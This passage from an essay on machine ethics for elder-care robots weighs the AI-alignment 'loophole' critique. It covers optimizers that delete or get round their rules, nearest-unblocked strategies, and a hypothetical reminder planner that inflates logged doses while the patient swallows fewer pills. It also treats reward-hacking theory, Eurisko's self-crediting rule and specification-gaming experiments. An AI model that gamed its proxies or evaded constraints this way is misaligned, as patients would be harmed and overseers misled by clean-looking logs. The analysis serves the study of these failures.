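The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) thinks a fixed boundary of this kind suits elderly care badly. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, she objects to the Andersons' reliance on ethicists, since reasonable people disagree about ethics and it is unclear what makes someone an expert. She argues that the people in care should say which values matter to them. She also finds the three duties too coarse, because they combine physical health with mental well-being and leave out dignity and privacy. The Andersons' system also applies its rule the same way to everyone, though one person may be glad if a robot checks on them whenever they sit still for a long time and another may find it unbearable.

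*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* similarly argues that ethical requirements vary too much between regions for one universal robot to suit them all. The Andersons have since tried giving some weight to public opinion, but in *Machine Ethics in Care* Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'. Her criticism is strongest where the patient alone bears the consequences and weaker where the patient's decision endangers someone else.

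Misselhorn proposes a hybrid design. The designers fix a framework of values, starting from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need to flourish. Interviews with elderly people make these values more specific. The robot then presents its user with scenarios, such as whether it should constantly report health data to a hospital, and infers from the answers how the user ranks the values. It keeps adjusting this ranking during use, and the user can overrule any decision. Misselhorn intends the design for people who live at home and can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, and she excludes care homes.

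Nobody has yet built such a robot. It would help with the person who hates being checked on, but not with the physician's typing error or an unrepresented side effect, because it would learn how much the listed values matter, not what is missing from the list. It would also be harder to inspect, because the single table of 1,024 rows would become a different table for each user and would change whenever the user corrected the robot. Misselhorn warns that systems that learn their ethics entirely from data are hard to predict, which is one reason she keeps the framework fixed.

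### How these failures compare with loopholes

Some of these failures look just like exploited loopholes, as when ALMI obeys the rule about assent and leaves an unconscious person on the floor, but they happen less often. If a gap in a rule matters on one morning in a thousand, a robot with nothing to gain from it will fail about that often, while a machine that scored higher by using the gap would try to bring about that situation every day.

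Defenders of rules might add that ordinary failures are local, repeatable and easy for a supervisor to see, and there is some evidence that they are local. The program used by Feng and colleagues found 20 conflicts that arose only in particular situations, and each depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system tracked. But a missing feature can affect far more people, since the side-effect problem could arise with any drug that has unpleasant effects.

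A fixed table makes a robot's mistakes repeatable, but the outcome can still vary. Winfield's robot ran the same program 33 times and saved two robots, one or none, depending on tiny differences in position and timing.

Supervisors may not see the problem either. The log of the robot with the wrong figure looks perfect, and ALMI's would too, because it would record that the robot had obeyed the rule about assent. Running the same software in many homes makes this worse. If 10,000 homes each meet a faulty rule once a year, the rule fails about 27 times a day in total. A nurse who visits one of those homes sees one odd event a year and has little reason to suspect a pattern unless somebody collects the reports.

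A single failure can also be just as bad without an optimizer. One missed dose of a heart drug may kill a patient before a supervisor corrects the rule the next day.

Fixing such failures often means giving the robot more information. The teams in the study by Feng and colleagues mostly added or refined rules, but they also added 15 new events or conditions for their systems to track. ALMI needs to recognize whether a person is responding to it. A robot that can do that may also be able to recognize when someone is absorbed in a television programme, which it would need to know for the television trick.

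## How a search finds a loophole

The loophole critique concerns machines that search for high-scoring plans, and some of its steps need a far more powerful machine than others.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm present the critique through a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them precisely throughout the universe and never revise them. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. A golem told to polish a dish might polish it until it is as thin as paper.

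Two properties make the genie dangerous. *Superpower* means it can reshape the world, so it will reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. *Literalness* means it recognizes only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps. If someone tells it to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience forever.

Muehlhauser and Helm then consider two places to put a rule. The first is outside the machine's goals, as a separate restriction on what the machine may do. They argue that a sufficiently powerful optimizer would treat such a rule as an obstacle and try to remove or get around it. It might delete the rule from its source code, or build new machines without it. People would have to outthink the machine to prevent this.

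The programmers can instead make the rule one of the machine's goals. The machine then has no reason to evade it, but the programmers must define its terms, such as "harm" in "Do not harm humans". If they define harm as pain in the nervous system, the machine could comply by making everyone unable to feel pain.

A reminder robot is as literal as the genie but has almost none of its power, so only part of this applies. To delete a rule, a machine needs write access to its own program and a model of itself that shows what the deletion would achieve, and to build a successor it needs much more. Getting round a rule is easier, because any procedure that scores the remaining options can do it. A bad definition can cause trouble even when the machine has no power at all, as ALMI's rule about assent did. More power lets a machine follow the bad definition to more extreme results.

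Muehlhauser and Helm also reject machines that, like MedEthEx, learn ethical principles from cases. Their first objection is that such a machine might pick up a coincidental pattern in its examples. This could happen in a small program too, but an ethicist can check all 18 of MedEthEx's possible cases. Their second objection, that a superintelligent machine would create circumstances unlike any of its examples, applies only to a machine that can transform its surroundings.

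Some critics accept that a machine's level of ability matters. Yampolskiy and Fox write in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that simple constraints have no value against AIs smarter than humans. They also note that machine ethics mostly discusses machines at or below roughly human intelligence. But they allow that ordinary law and humanlike morality may be enough early on, while AIs are near the human level and perhaps have humanlike motives.

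### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains how a machine can get round a rule without tampering with it. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most like a forbidden one among those the rule does not cover.

Suppose a machine maximizes a utility function *Uᵢ*, and its best available option is *Xᵢ*, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty *Pᵢ*, worth −100 for anything in a category meant to cover *Xᵢ* and similar options, and 0 for everything else. The new function is *Uᵢ*₊₁ = *Uᵢ* + *Pᵢ*. This rules out *Xᵢ*, but whatever made *Xᵢ* score well is still part of the function. The new best option may be one that resembles *Xᵢ* but falls just outside the category.

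Arbital's example is an AI that maximizes human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to administer heroin. They penalize heroin, so it turns to cocaine, and when they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. Later patches lead it to pay people to administer the heroin, and then to plan an advertising campaign for the drug. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

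Three of the six patches in this story fail only after the AI becomes more intelligent and gains new options. For example, if its ability had stayed fixed after the penalty on advertising, it would still be taking out the garbage. The other three patches fail without any such change, because the AI already has another option just outside the new category.

Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem:

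- The machine chooses actions for their consequences, or conducts some other search in which a neighbour of the blocked option can meet the same criterion.
- The domain is too rich for people to be certain that they have described all the relevant neighbours.
- The machine does not have a complete specification of what people value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second precondition. If a program's utility function penalizes playing in the centre, its designers can check the whole game and confirm that no other square works almost like the centre but falls outside their definition of it. Chess is far too large to check this way, but it does not meet the third precondition. A chess program can have an exact definition of a win, so no one has to keep patching its definition of good play.

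Arbital also describes a hypothetical early chess program that chooses moves by their consequences, but does so badly. It might keep moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers banned that move, it might move the queen to the left edge for the same strange reasons. So even a weak machine can have this problem if its search uses a poor criterion.

### The reminder robot against the three preconditions

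The Andersons' 2017 robot does not meet the first precondition, because it does not predict the results of its actions. If an engineer forbade "remind" in some situation, the robot would take the next action in its ranking, which might be "warn". That could be a mistake, but an inspector could find it in advance by reading the table.

The second precondition is harder to judge. The entry *rich domain* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, calls a domain rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily use its known mechanics to rule out particular events. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* shows how easily a small domain can become rich. In a real-world game of chess, a player could bribe the opponent with candy, drug them, or switch the pieces while they look away.

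A patient's home is rich in this way, but the robot's decision problem is small. Its ten yes-or-no perceptions have 1,024 combinations, fewer than the 19,683 ways to fill nine tic-tac-toe squares with a blank, X or O. Its actions can still wake someone or interrupt a phone call, but it cannot search for those effects.

The robot meets the third precondition because its seven duties are an incomplete account of what matters to a patient. It is therefore protected mainly by its lack of search and the small number of situations it can distinguish, and very little by the quality of its values. If an upgrade removes the first two protections, the problem can appear even if the rules get no worse.

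### A planner for the reminder robot

In this hypothetical example, with invented numbers, an engineer gives a reminder robot a planner that compares plans for a whole day. The patient should take four pills a day at set times. The robot logs a dose when the patient presses a button to acknowledge it, and the planner maximizes the number of logged doses. This number is a *proxy*, a measurable score that a system is built to maximize in place of what its designers want, which here is for the patient to swallow the pills. To protect the patient's peace and quiet, a rule limits the robot to six reminders a day.

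| Plan | Reminders | Within the limit? | Doses logged (proxy) | Pills swallowed (real benefit) | Winner so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait for the patient to remember | 0 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | Plan 1 |
| 2. Remind once at each dose time | 4 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.7 | Plan 2 |
| 3. Do the same, but repeat the first two reminders that fail | Up to 6 | Yes | 3.3 | 3.1 | Plan 3 |
| 4. Repeat every ten minutes until the patient presses the button | Up to 20 | No | 3.8 | 3.2 | Plan 3 |
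| 5. Remind during the patient's favourite television programmes | 4 | Yes | 3.7 | 1.5 | Plan 5 |
| 6. Ask at breakfast for all four button presses in advance | 1 | Yes | 3.9 | 1.2 | Plan 6 |

The doses and pills are daily averages. The last column shows which plan wins if the planner has considered only the plans down to that row.

At first a longer list helps the patient, who goes from one pill a day to about three. When the planner reaches plan 5, logged doses rise again but the number of pills falls by half. The engineer, who sees only the log, would conclude that the planner keeps improving.

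The limit on reminders makes things worse when the list has five plans. Without it, the planner would choose plan 4, and the patient would put up with a lot of nagging but swallow 3.2 pills. The limit removes plan 4, so the planner chooses plan 5 and the patient swallows 1.5. Once plan 6 is on the list, the limit makes no difference, because plan 6 scores highest with or without it.

Suppose the engineer finds out and bans the planner from giving reminders during television programmes and from asking the patient to press the button in advance. The planner might then time its reminders for when the patient is on the phone to his daughter. He would press the button just as quickly, and for the same reason.

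A planner with limited abilities can do all of this. It only needs to control the timing of reminders, estimate how often the patient presses the button under different conditions, and compare the results. It could make those estimates from a few months of logs, without any concept of television or medicine.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, explain why optimizers often end up at the edge of what their rules permit. In a linear problem with a bounded optimum, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. They also suggest a test, which they apply to companies. If removing a law would raise a company's profit, its best strategy was already at the limit of that law. Plan 3 passes this test when plan 4 is the alternative, but plan 6 does not, because it exploits the way the robot logs doses and uses only one of its six reminders. Tightening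 the limit would therefore not prevent plan 6.

LaCroix and Bengio also argue that the number of rules needed to approximate a principle such as "do no harm" grows, possibly exponentially, with the number of dimensions in the action space. A few rules might be enough for a robot that controls only the timing of reminders. If it also chose their wording, volume and tone of voice, the engineer would have to consider how all four combine.

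In a reply to Arbital's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people would probably never build systems that maximize an explicit goal and exclude bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He may be right about people who build advanced AI. But the engineer in this example might build such a system, because it works well when there are three plans on the list.

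### The chance of finding a loophole

The table puts the loopholes in rows 5 and 6, but a real planner might come across one early, late or never. A simple model shows how the length of the search matters. Suppose that the planner generates plans at random, and that each has probability *p* of being a loophole that outscores every honest plan. The probability that *n* independent plans include at least one loophole is

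1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Since the planner always takes the highest-scoring plan, this is also the probability that it chooses a loophole. If *p* is one in a million, a planner that compares six plans has about a 0.0006% chance of choosing a loophole. The chance rises to about 1% with ten thousand plans, 63% with a million and 95% with three million. A system's *optimization strength* is the size of the space of actions or plans it can search for the one that scores highest on its objective. In this model, increasing optimization strength can make a negligible risk nearly certain, even though the rules stay the same.

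The value of *p* depends on the robot. If its action set contains no loopholes, *p* is zero and no search will find one. A new sensor might raise *p* by letting the robot detect when the television is on. Real planners rarely draw plans at random. Many make small changes to the best plan so far, which can lead to a loophole much faster if each step towards it raises the score.

The number of robots can matter too. If 10,000 robots each generate six new plans a day, the fleet produces 60,000 plans a day and will find a loophole about every 17 days on average. A larger fleet is no more likely to find one if all the robots use the same six plans, which an engineer has checked.

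Language models often use a similar procedure, generating *n* answers and keeping the one that an imperfect scoring model rates highest. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the chosen answer scores at least as well as a newly generated one with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 86% when *n* is six. But its shortfall in true quality can grow roughly with the square root of *n*. The paper's method adds randomness to the choice, so the system does not always keep the highest-scoring answer. This caps how much the chosen answer can benefit from scoring errors, however large *n* becomes.

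### When a proxy is safe to maximize

A designer might hope to avoid all this by choosing a better proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy while failing the purpose behind it. They consider policies, which specify how a system acts in every situation, and write *J*(π) for the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

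*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the true reward in the planner example is the number of pills swallowed, the proxy is unhackable on plans 1 to 4, because ranking them by logged doses or by pills swallowed gives the same order. Adding plan 5 makes the proxy hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. So having few policies does not by itself make a proxy safe.

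Their first theorem covers policies that can involve chance, such as giving a reminder with probability 0.7. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the true reward distinguishes between at least some policies. An unhackable proxy over the set of all such policies must either give every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or rank them all exactly as the true reward does.

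A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the proxy and the true reward rank policies the same way, some small change in those frequencies will raise the proxy value and lower the true value. That change is always available if policies can choose actions with any probability. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not rule out such changes, because the frequencies can still shift slightly in every direction.

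The second theorem is about finite sets of policies. For any true reward and any such set, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies but does not copy the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues required only that two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, requiring that the lists of frequencies that describe the policies not all lie on a single line. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies that it originally ranked differently become tied. The resulting proxy loses some of the information in the true ranking but does not reverse the order of any policies.

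The first theorem supports the critics' case, even for robots with very few actions. A robot that can only remind or wait has infinitely many policies if it can learn any probability of reminding. The theorem also gives reason to doubt that a task is safe because it is narrow. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for people's broader values, so it will be hackable over all policies.

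The second theorem gives defenders of rule-based robots limited support. A fixed table gives a robot a finite set of policies, so the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the engineer may not have picked it. A finite set can also be enormous. The number of ways to assign one of six actions to each of 1,024 combinations of perceptions is 6¹⁰²⁴, which has 797 digits. The table is easy to inspect because the designers have chosen one of these policies and the robot does not search through the others.

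Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict standard, and a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if no search would reach them. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that stronger optimization of a proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments, and that the effect was milder in agents that gave little weight to the future. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who rely on rewards must limit either the set of policies or the optimization, and the 2017 care robot has both limits.

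A planner also has to predict what each plan will lead to, and a better proxy cannot fix errors in those predictions. The planner could count swallowed pills correctly and still choose a bad plan if it wrongly predicted how the patient would react. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy on a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe predictive model. But it also derives a planning horizon within which a slightly wrong model cannot lead to more than a chosen amount of harm, which gives designers a reason to keep a robot's plans short.

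Small errors in a proxy can also have large effects. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. The goal gives a large reward *M*, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time elsewhere before it can get any more reward. If the proxy adds a reward of *M*/20 for being in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal. A logged dose is such an intermediate state. The result depends on the agent comparing long-run averages, and the 2017 robot does not do this.

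### Values that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines objectives that leave out some of what a person values. In its model, the world has *L* attributes, such as health, quiet and company, and the person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot's proxy objective covers fewer than *L* attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can be.

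If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. The robot has no reason to spend resources on those attributes, and can always use those resources to raise the proxy a little more.

This may or may not be bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

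- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers all such proxies. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy it.

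This supports the critics, because the duties of a care robot are always likely to leave something out. But the model assumes that the robot maximizes its proxy, which a robot that searches little will not do. A rule can also keep an omitted attribute from falling too far. The limit of six reminders a day protects the patient's quiet in this way, since even the worst permitted day has only six interruptions. It doesn't protect his health, and he could die if the planner stops him taking a heart drug.

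Another of their results supports the defenders. If the robot cannot change any attribute that its objective omits, and the objective values the remaining attributes correctly, then every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is the best formal case for giving a robot few actions, but the condition is hard to meet. Even a spoken reminder affects the patient's quiet, mood and privacy, so a robot with few actions meets the condition only if its objective covers all of these.

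Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens if people can update the objective. In the worst case, the robot might do great harm for a tiny gain on its proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, its objective includes the attributes the person currently cares about most, and people revise the objective before the robot has changed much, then each round leaves the person better off until the most important attributes matter about equally.

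This supports relying on human supervision, but in the model, people see the true state of the world before each update. A nurse comes close to that by counting the pills, but not by reading the log, which records only the proxy.

### Could a few constraints be enough?

*Chaining the evil genie*, a 2022 piece by the pseudonymous writer titotal, argues that stories like the heroin one are weaker evidence than they seem that patching is hopeless. In these stories, someone proposes a goal, someone else finds a catastrophic loophole, and after a few rounds everyone gives up. But each new constraint may make the next loophole harder to carry out. If the chance of an AI takeover falls from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the exercise is more like debugging a program.

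titotal compares two levels of ability: *X*, which an AI needs to take over the world without constraints, and *Y*, which it needs to do so with them. If designers can push *Y* far above *X*, the first AIs capable of general reasoning will probably fall short of it. titotal suggests three kinds of constraint: a goal that brings no further reward once the AI has reached it, a time limit, and a condition that the AI gains nothing if it causes a death. The combined version asks an AI to make at most a million paperclips within a year for under $10,000, without causing any deaths or greatly shortening anyone's life.

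This is a reasonable reply to the claim that no set of constraints could prevent a catastrophe. It works less well for care robots, because their loopholes can be easy to carry out. The planner's goal is already bounded, since it can log at most four doses a day, and each plan lasts only a day. Plan 6 satisfies both constraints and needs only one reminder, fewer than plan 2 or plan 3. The condition about deaths would exclude plan 6 only if the robot could predict that the missed doses would kill the patient, and most missed doses don't. titotal accepts that constraints against extinction would not necessarily make a system safe in the ordinary sense.

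Constraints still make loopholes harder to find, on a smaller scale. Suppose the engineer adds a sensor and lets the robot log a dose only if the patient opens the pillbox within five minutes of pressing the button. Asking for four presses at breakfast no longer works. A patient who wants to get back to his programme might still open the box and shut it again, but a planner that considers only a few plans may never find a way to encourage that.

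The engineer can stop there only as long as the planner stays as it is. Arbital's *Patch resistance* warns that anything people had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher level. titotal's argument also depends on the AI's ability staying below *Y*. The two sides mostly disagree about how long a system will stay below the level its constraints can handle. An engineer who controls a single product's upgrades can judge that more easily than someone predicting the future of AI.

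### A list of permitted plans

As a remedy, Arbital recommends that AIs choose only from conservative categories of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than from every imaginable strategy that isn't banned. Yampolskiy and Fox describe a similar way to confine a very intelligent AI, in which people ask it only questions with predefined answers that they could check without its help. A scientist with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to test first. A wrong answer would waste time, but the AI could not introduce a dangerous cure of its own design.

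The care robot's six permitted actions look much like the alignment researchers' fixed list. The Andersons fixed their list because their method needs a score for every action, and the alignment researchers fixed theirs because they did not trust prohibitions. This agreement between the two fields is unusual, and it suggests that the critique is weaker against a short list of permitted actions than against a long list of forbidden ones.

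However, the engineer would have to approve whole plans for the list, including their timing, because a planner could carry out the television trick using only "remind". If the list contained only plans 1 to 3, the planner would choose plan 3, and the patient would swallow about three pills a day. Before adding another plan, the engineer would have to test it and count the pills, because plan 6 looks best when judged by the log alone.

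## Loopholes found by simple optimizers

The planner that asks for four button presses at breakfast is hypothetical, but real programs with no better understanding of their surroundings have been finding loopholes since at least 1981. They worked in narrow domains, and some could take very few actions, but they all had a score and a way to search for higher ones.

### Eurisko and the naval wargame

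Eurisko was a program for discovering new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. In 1981 its author, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used it to enter a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame he had never played. Each player in the game spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships.

The domain was narrow but allowed many designs. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports about 50 design choices per ship, most with around ten options, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts, such as armour and energy guns, and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for a design rule to explain the result. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) reports that the program ran some 10,000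 battles.

The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated to be best. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 50 ships and its opponent lost its entire fleet.

Some of this was sound design, but some relied on loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before.

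The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to stop the strangest tactics. Lenat describes three of the changes in the 1983 paper and in a companion paper, *Nature of Heuristics II*.

| Tactic in 1981 | Rule change for 1982 |
|---|---|
| Fighters carry just enough launching equipment to reach the battle without a carrier, then drop it. | Such fighters became illegal. |
| Warships serve as the fuel tenders that must stay behind the front line, and swap places with damaged ships. | Swapping places stopped being so quick. |
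| A tiny ship that nobody can hit holds the line while the rest of the fleet makes repairs. | Repairs became illegal. |

The first two tactics came from the same rule of thumb: let one thing fill two roles. In arithmetic, it turns adding two numbers into adding a number to itself, which leads to the idea of doubling. In the wargame, it led to a fighter that was its own carrier.

According to *Nature of Heuristics II*, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one new tactic, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, because swapping places had kept damaged ships from weakening the front line, and sinking them also removed them. Eurisko's 1982 fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armour, won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered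 and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for these results because he reviewed Eurisko's work every morning and removed rules that looked wrong. Eurisko first found the self-launching fighter more or less by accident and did not identify it as valuable. The story also depends heavily on Lenat's own account. Eurisko's code was not public until his death in 2023, according to LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write.

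The loopholes defeated the organizers' purpose but not Lenat's, since he wanted to win. In one run, however, the program defeated his purpose as well. Eurisko gave every concept and rule a numerical worth, and recorded which rule had created each new concept. Johnson reports that one new rule kept gaining worth although it did nothing useful. It found the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator.

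### Searches with no concepts at all

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Some of these systems had no concepts of any kind, whereas Eurisko at least had a concept of armour. The collection is a sequel to one from 2020 about digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that score best.

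In a case from 2002, Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to try to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. They left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. The search could change only the switches that connected the remaining components, and it scored each circuit on two milliseconds of output. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score but did not oscillate steadily. It was a radio receiver that used metal tracks on the circuit board as an antenna. The signals it picked up from nearby computers were regular enough to pass for an oscillation for two milliseconds.

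The search had no representation of radio waves or the laboratory. Bird and Layzell knew every switch it could set, but they did not foresee what the switches could do in a room with computers. A small set of actions can have many more effects, and a search can exploit effects it does not represent.

Safeguards sometimes hide such possibilities by accident. Researchers who train simulated robots to walk usually end a trial when the robot falls, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. One team removed this cutoff from a humanoid robot to see what other gaits a search would find. They assumed its feet would have to touch the ground some of the time. Instead, the robot fell over immediately and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. A six-legged robot in the 2020 collection had done much the same by turning upside down.

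Patches also failed to end the exploits in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, which two teams of agents learned to play by reinforcement learning. The playing area had no edge, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps out through the corners of the new boundary, where the seekers could not use them, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. Both tricks exploited flaws in the simulated physics.

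Stories like these show what can happen but not how often, because people retell the surprising results and forget the rest. The stories also rarely compare a weaker agent with a stronger one on the same task.

### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made that comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the first systematic study of how reward hacking changes with capability. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks, trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, and measured how well the networks did on the true objective. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending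 on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true performance fall as networks grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
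| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

True performance fell in five cases. In four of these, behaviour changed suddenly at some level of capability (a *phase transition*), and the proxy rose while true performance fell.

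The clearest example is a car that has to merge onto a highway. The network driving it receives the positions and speeds of the car and its nearest neighbours, and controls only the car's acceleration. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

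A made-up example shows why this scores well. Suppose twenty cars are travelling at 100 km/h and one is waiting to join them. If it merges and everyone slows to 94, the average speed is 94. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 20 × 100 / 21, or about 95. But if each car has ten kilometres to go, the average journey takes 6.4 minutes when the waiting car merges and 8.9 minutes when it waits an hour on the ramp first.

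In the COVID task, the agent could only tighten restrictions, relax them or leave them unchanged each day. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. However, the proxy did not include political drawbacks, and Pan and colleagues counted restricting people's lives before clear signs of infection as one.

Network size is only one way to make an agent more capable, so Pan and colleagues also tried three others, each on a single task:

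- **Finer actions.** When the cars could control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed about the same and true performance fell.
- **Better observations.** More COVID testing gave the agent a more accurate picture of the epidemic. The proxy score again changed little, and true performance fell slightly.
- **Longer training.** In Riverraid, true performance rose at first and then fell as training continued.

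These results matter for a care robot because an engineer could make any of these changes without editing its rules. A better sensor or a more precise motor looks like simply an improvement.

A designer who checked whether each proxy usually rose and fell with the true objective would have missed most of the proxies that failed. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed was negatively correlated with the true objective.

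Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect a harmful policy by comparing its actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. The three detectors they report did well on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one, and guessing would score 50%. On the merging task with the average-speed proxy, two of them scored 53% and 55%.

### When more capability did no harm

Larger networks did no overall harm with four of the nine proxies. In one of the Riverraid tasks, the proxy rewarded surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was to score points. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both scores rose. Even in this task, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything.

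Whether a proxy does harm also depends on which kind of capability increases. The other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, did no harm as networks grew, but it was the one that led to worse results after long training.

The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one did harm. The other five measured something different, covered too small an area or left something out, and four did harm. Nine cases chosen by the researchers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes. For a care robot, it suggests that leaving out a duty is worse than ranking it slightly too low.

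### A narrow medical task

The insulin task is the closest of the four to a medication reminder. Every five minutes, the agent received the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses for the past four hours and chose the next dose. It had no other information about the patient and could take no other action.

The proxy was a standard medical measure of the patient's risk of a dangerous fall in blood sugar. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as minimizing the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, because a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much extra insulin that their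 treatment cost more overall.

The experiment shows that a system with one task and one type of action can get steadily worse at something its user cares about while its main score improves. It gives no evidence that a more capable controller would give dangerous doses, because the patient was better off by the medical measure and the harm was financial. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might not consider the expense a harm.

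The treatment in this case became more expensive gradually, with no phase transition. Each change was less obvious than a car stopping on a ramp, and a doctor who reviewed only the glucose readings would approve every upgrade. But a gradual change is easier to project, so anyone who tracked the insulin bill could see where it was heading.

### The vegan Pac-Man

The agents in Pan and colleagues' study had flawed scores but no explicit ethical rules. Other researchers have imposed such rules on learning agents, often in the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. After eating a large pellet, he can also eat ghosts for extra points. A "vegan" Pac-Man must never eat a ghost, so the rule conflicts with the score.

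A program called a normative supervisor can enforce the rule. Before each move, it translates the rules and the state of the game into logic and works out which moves are forbidden. The agent then takes the highest-valued move that remains. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor allows only the least serious violations.

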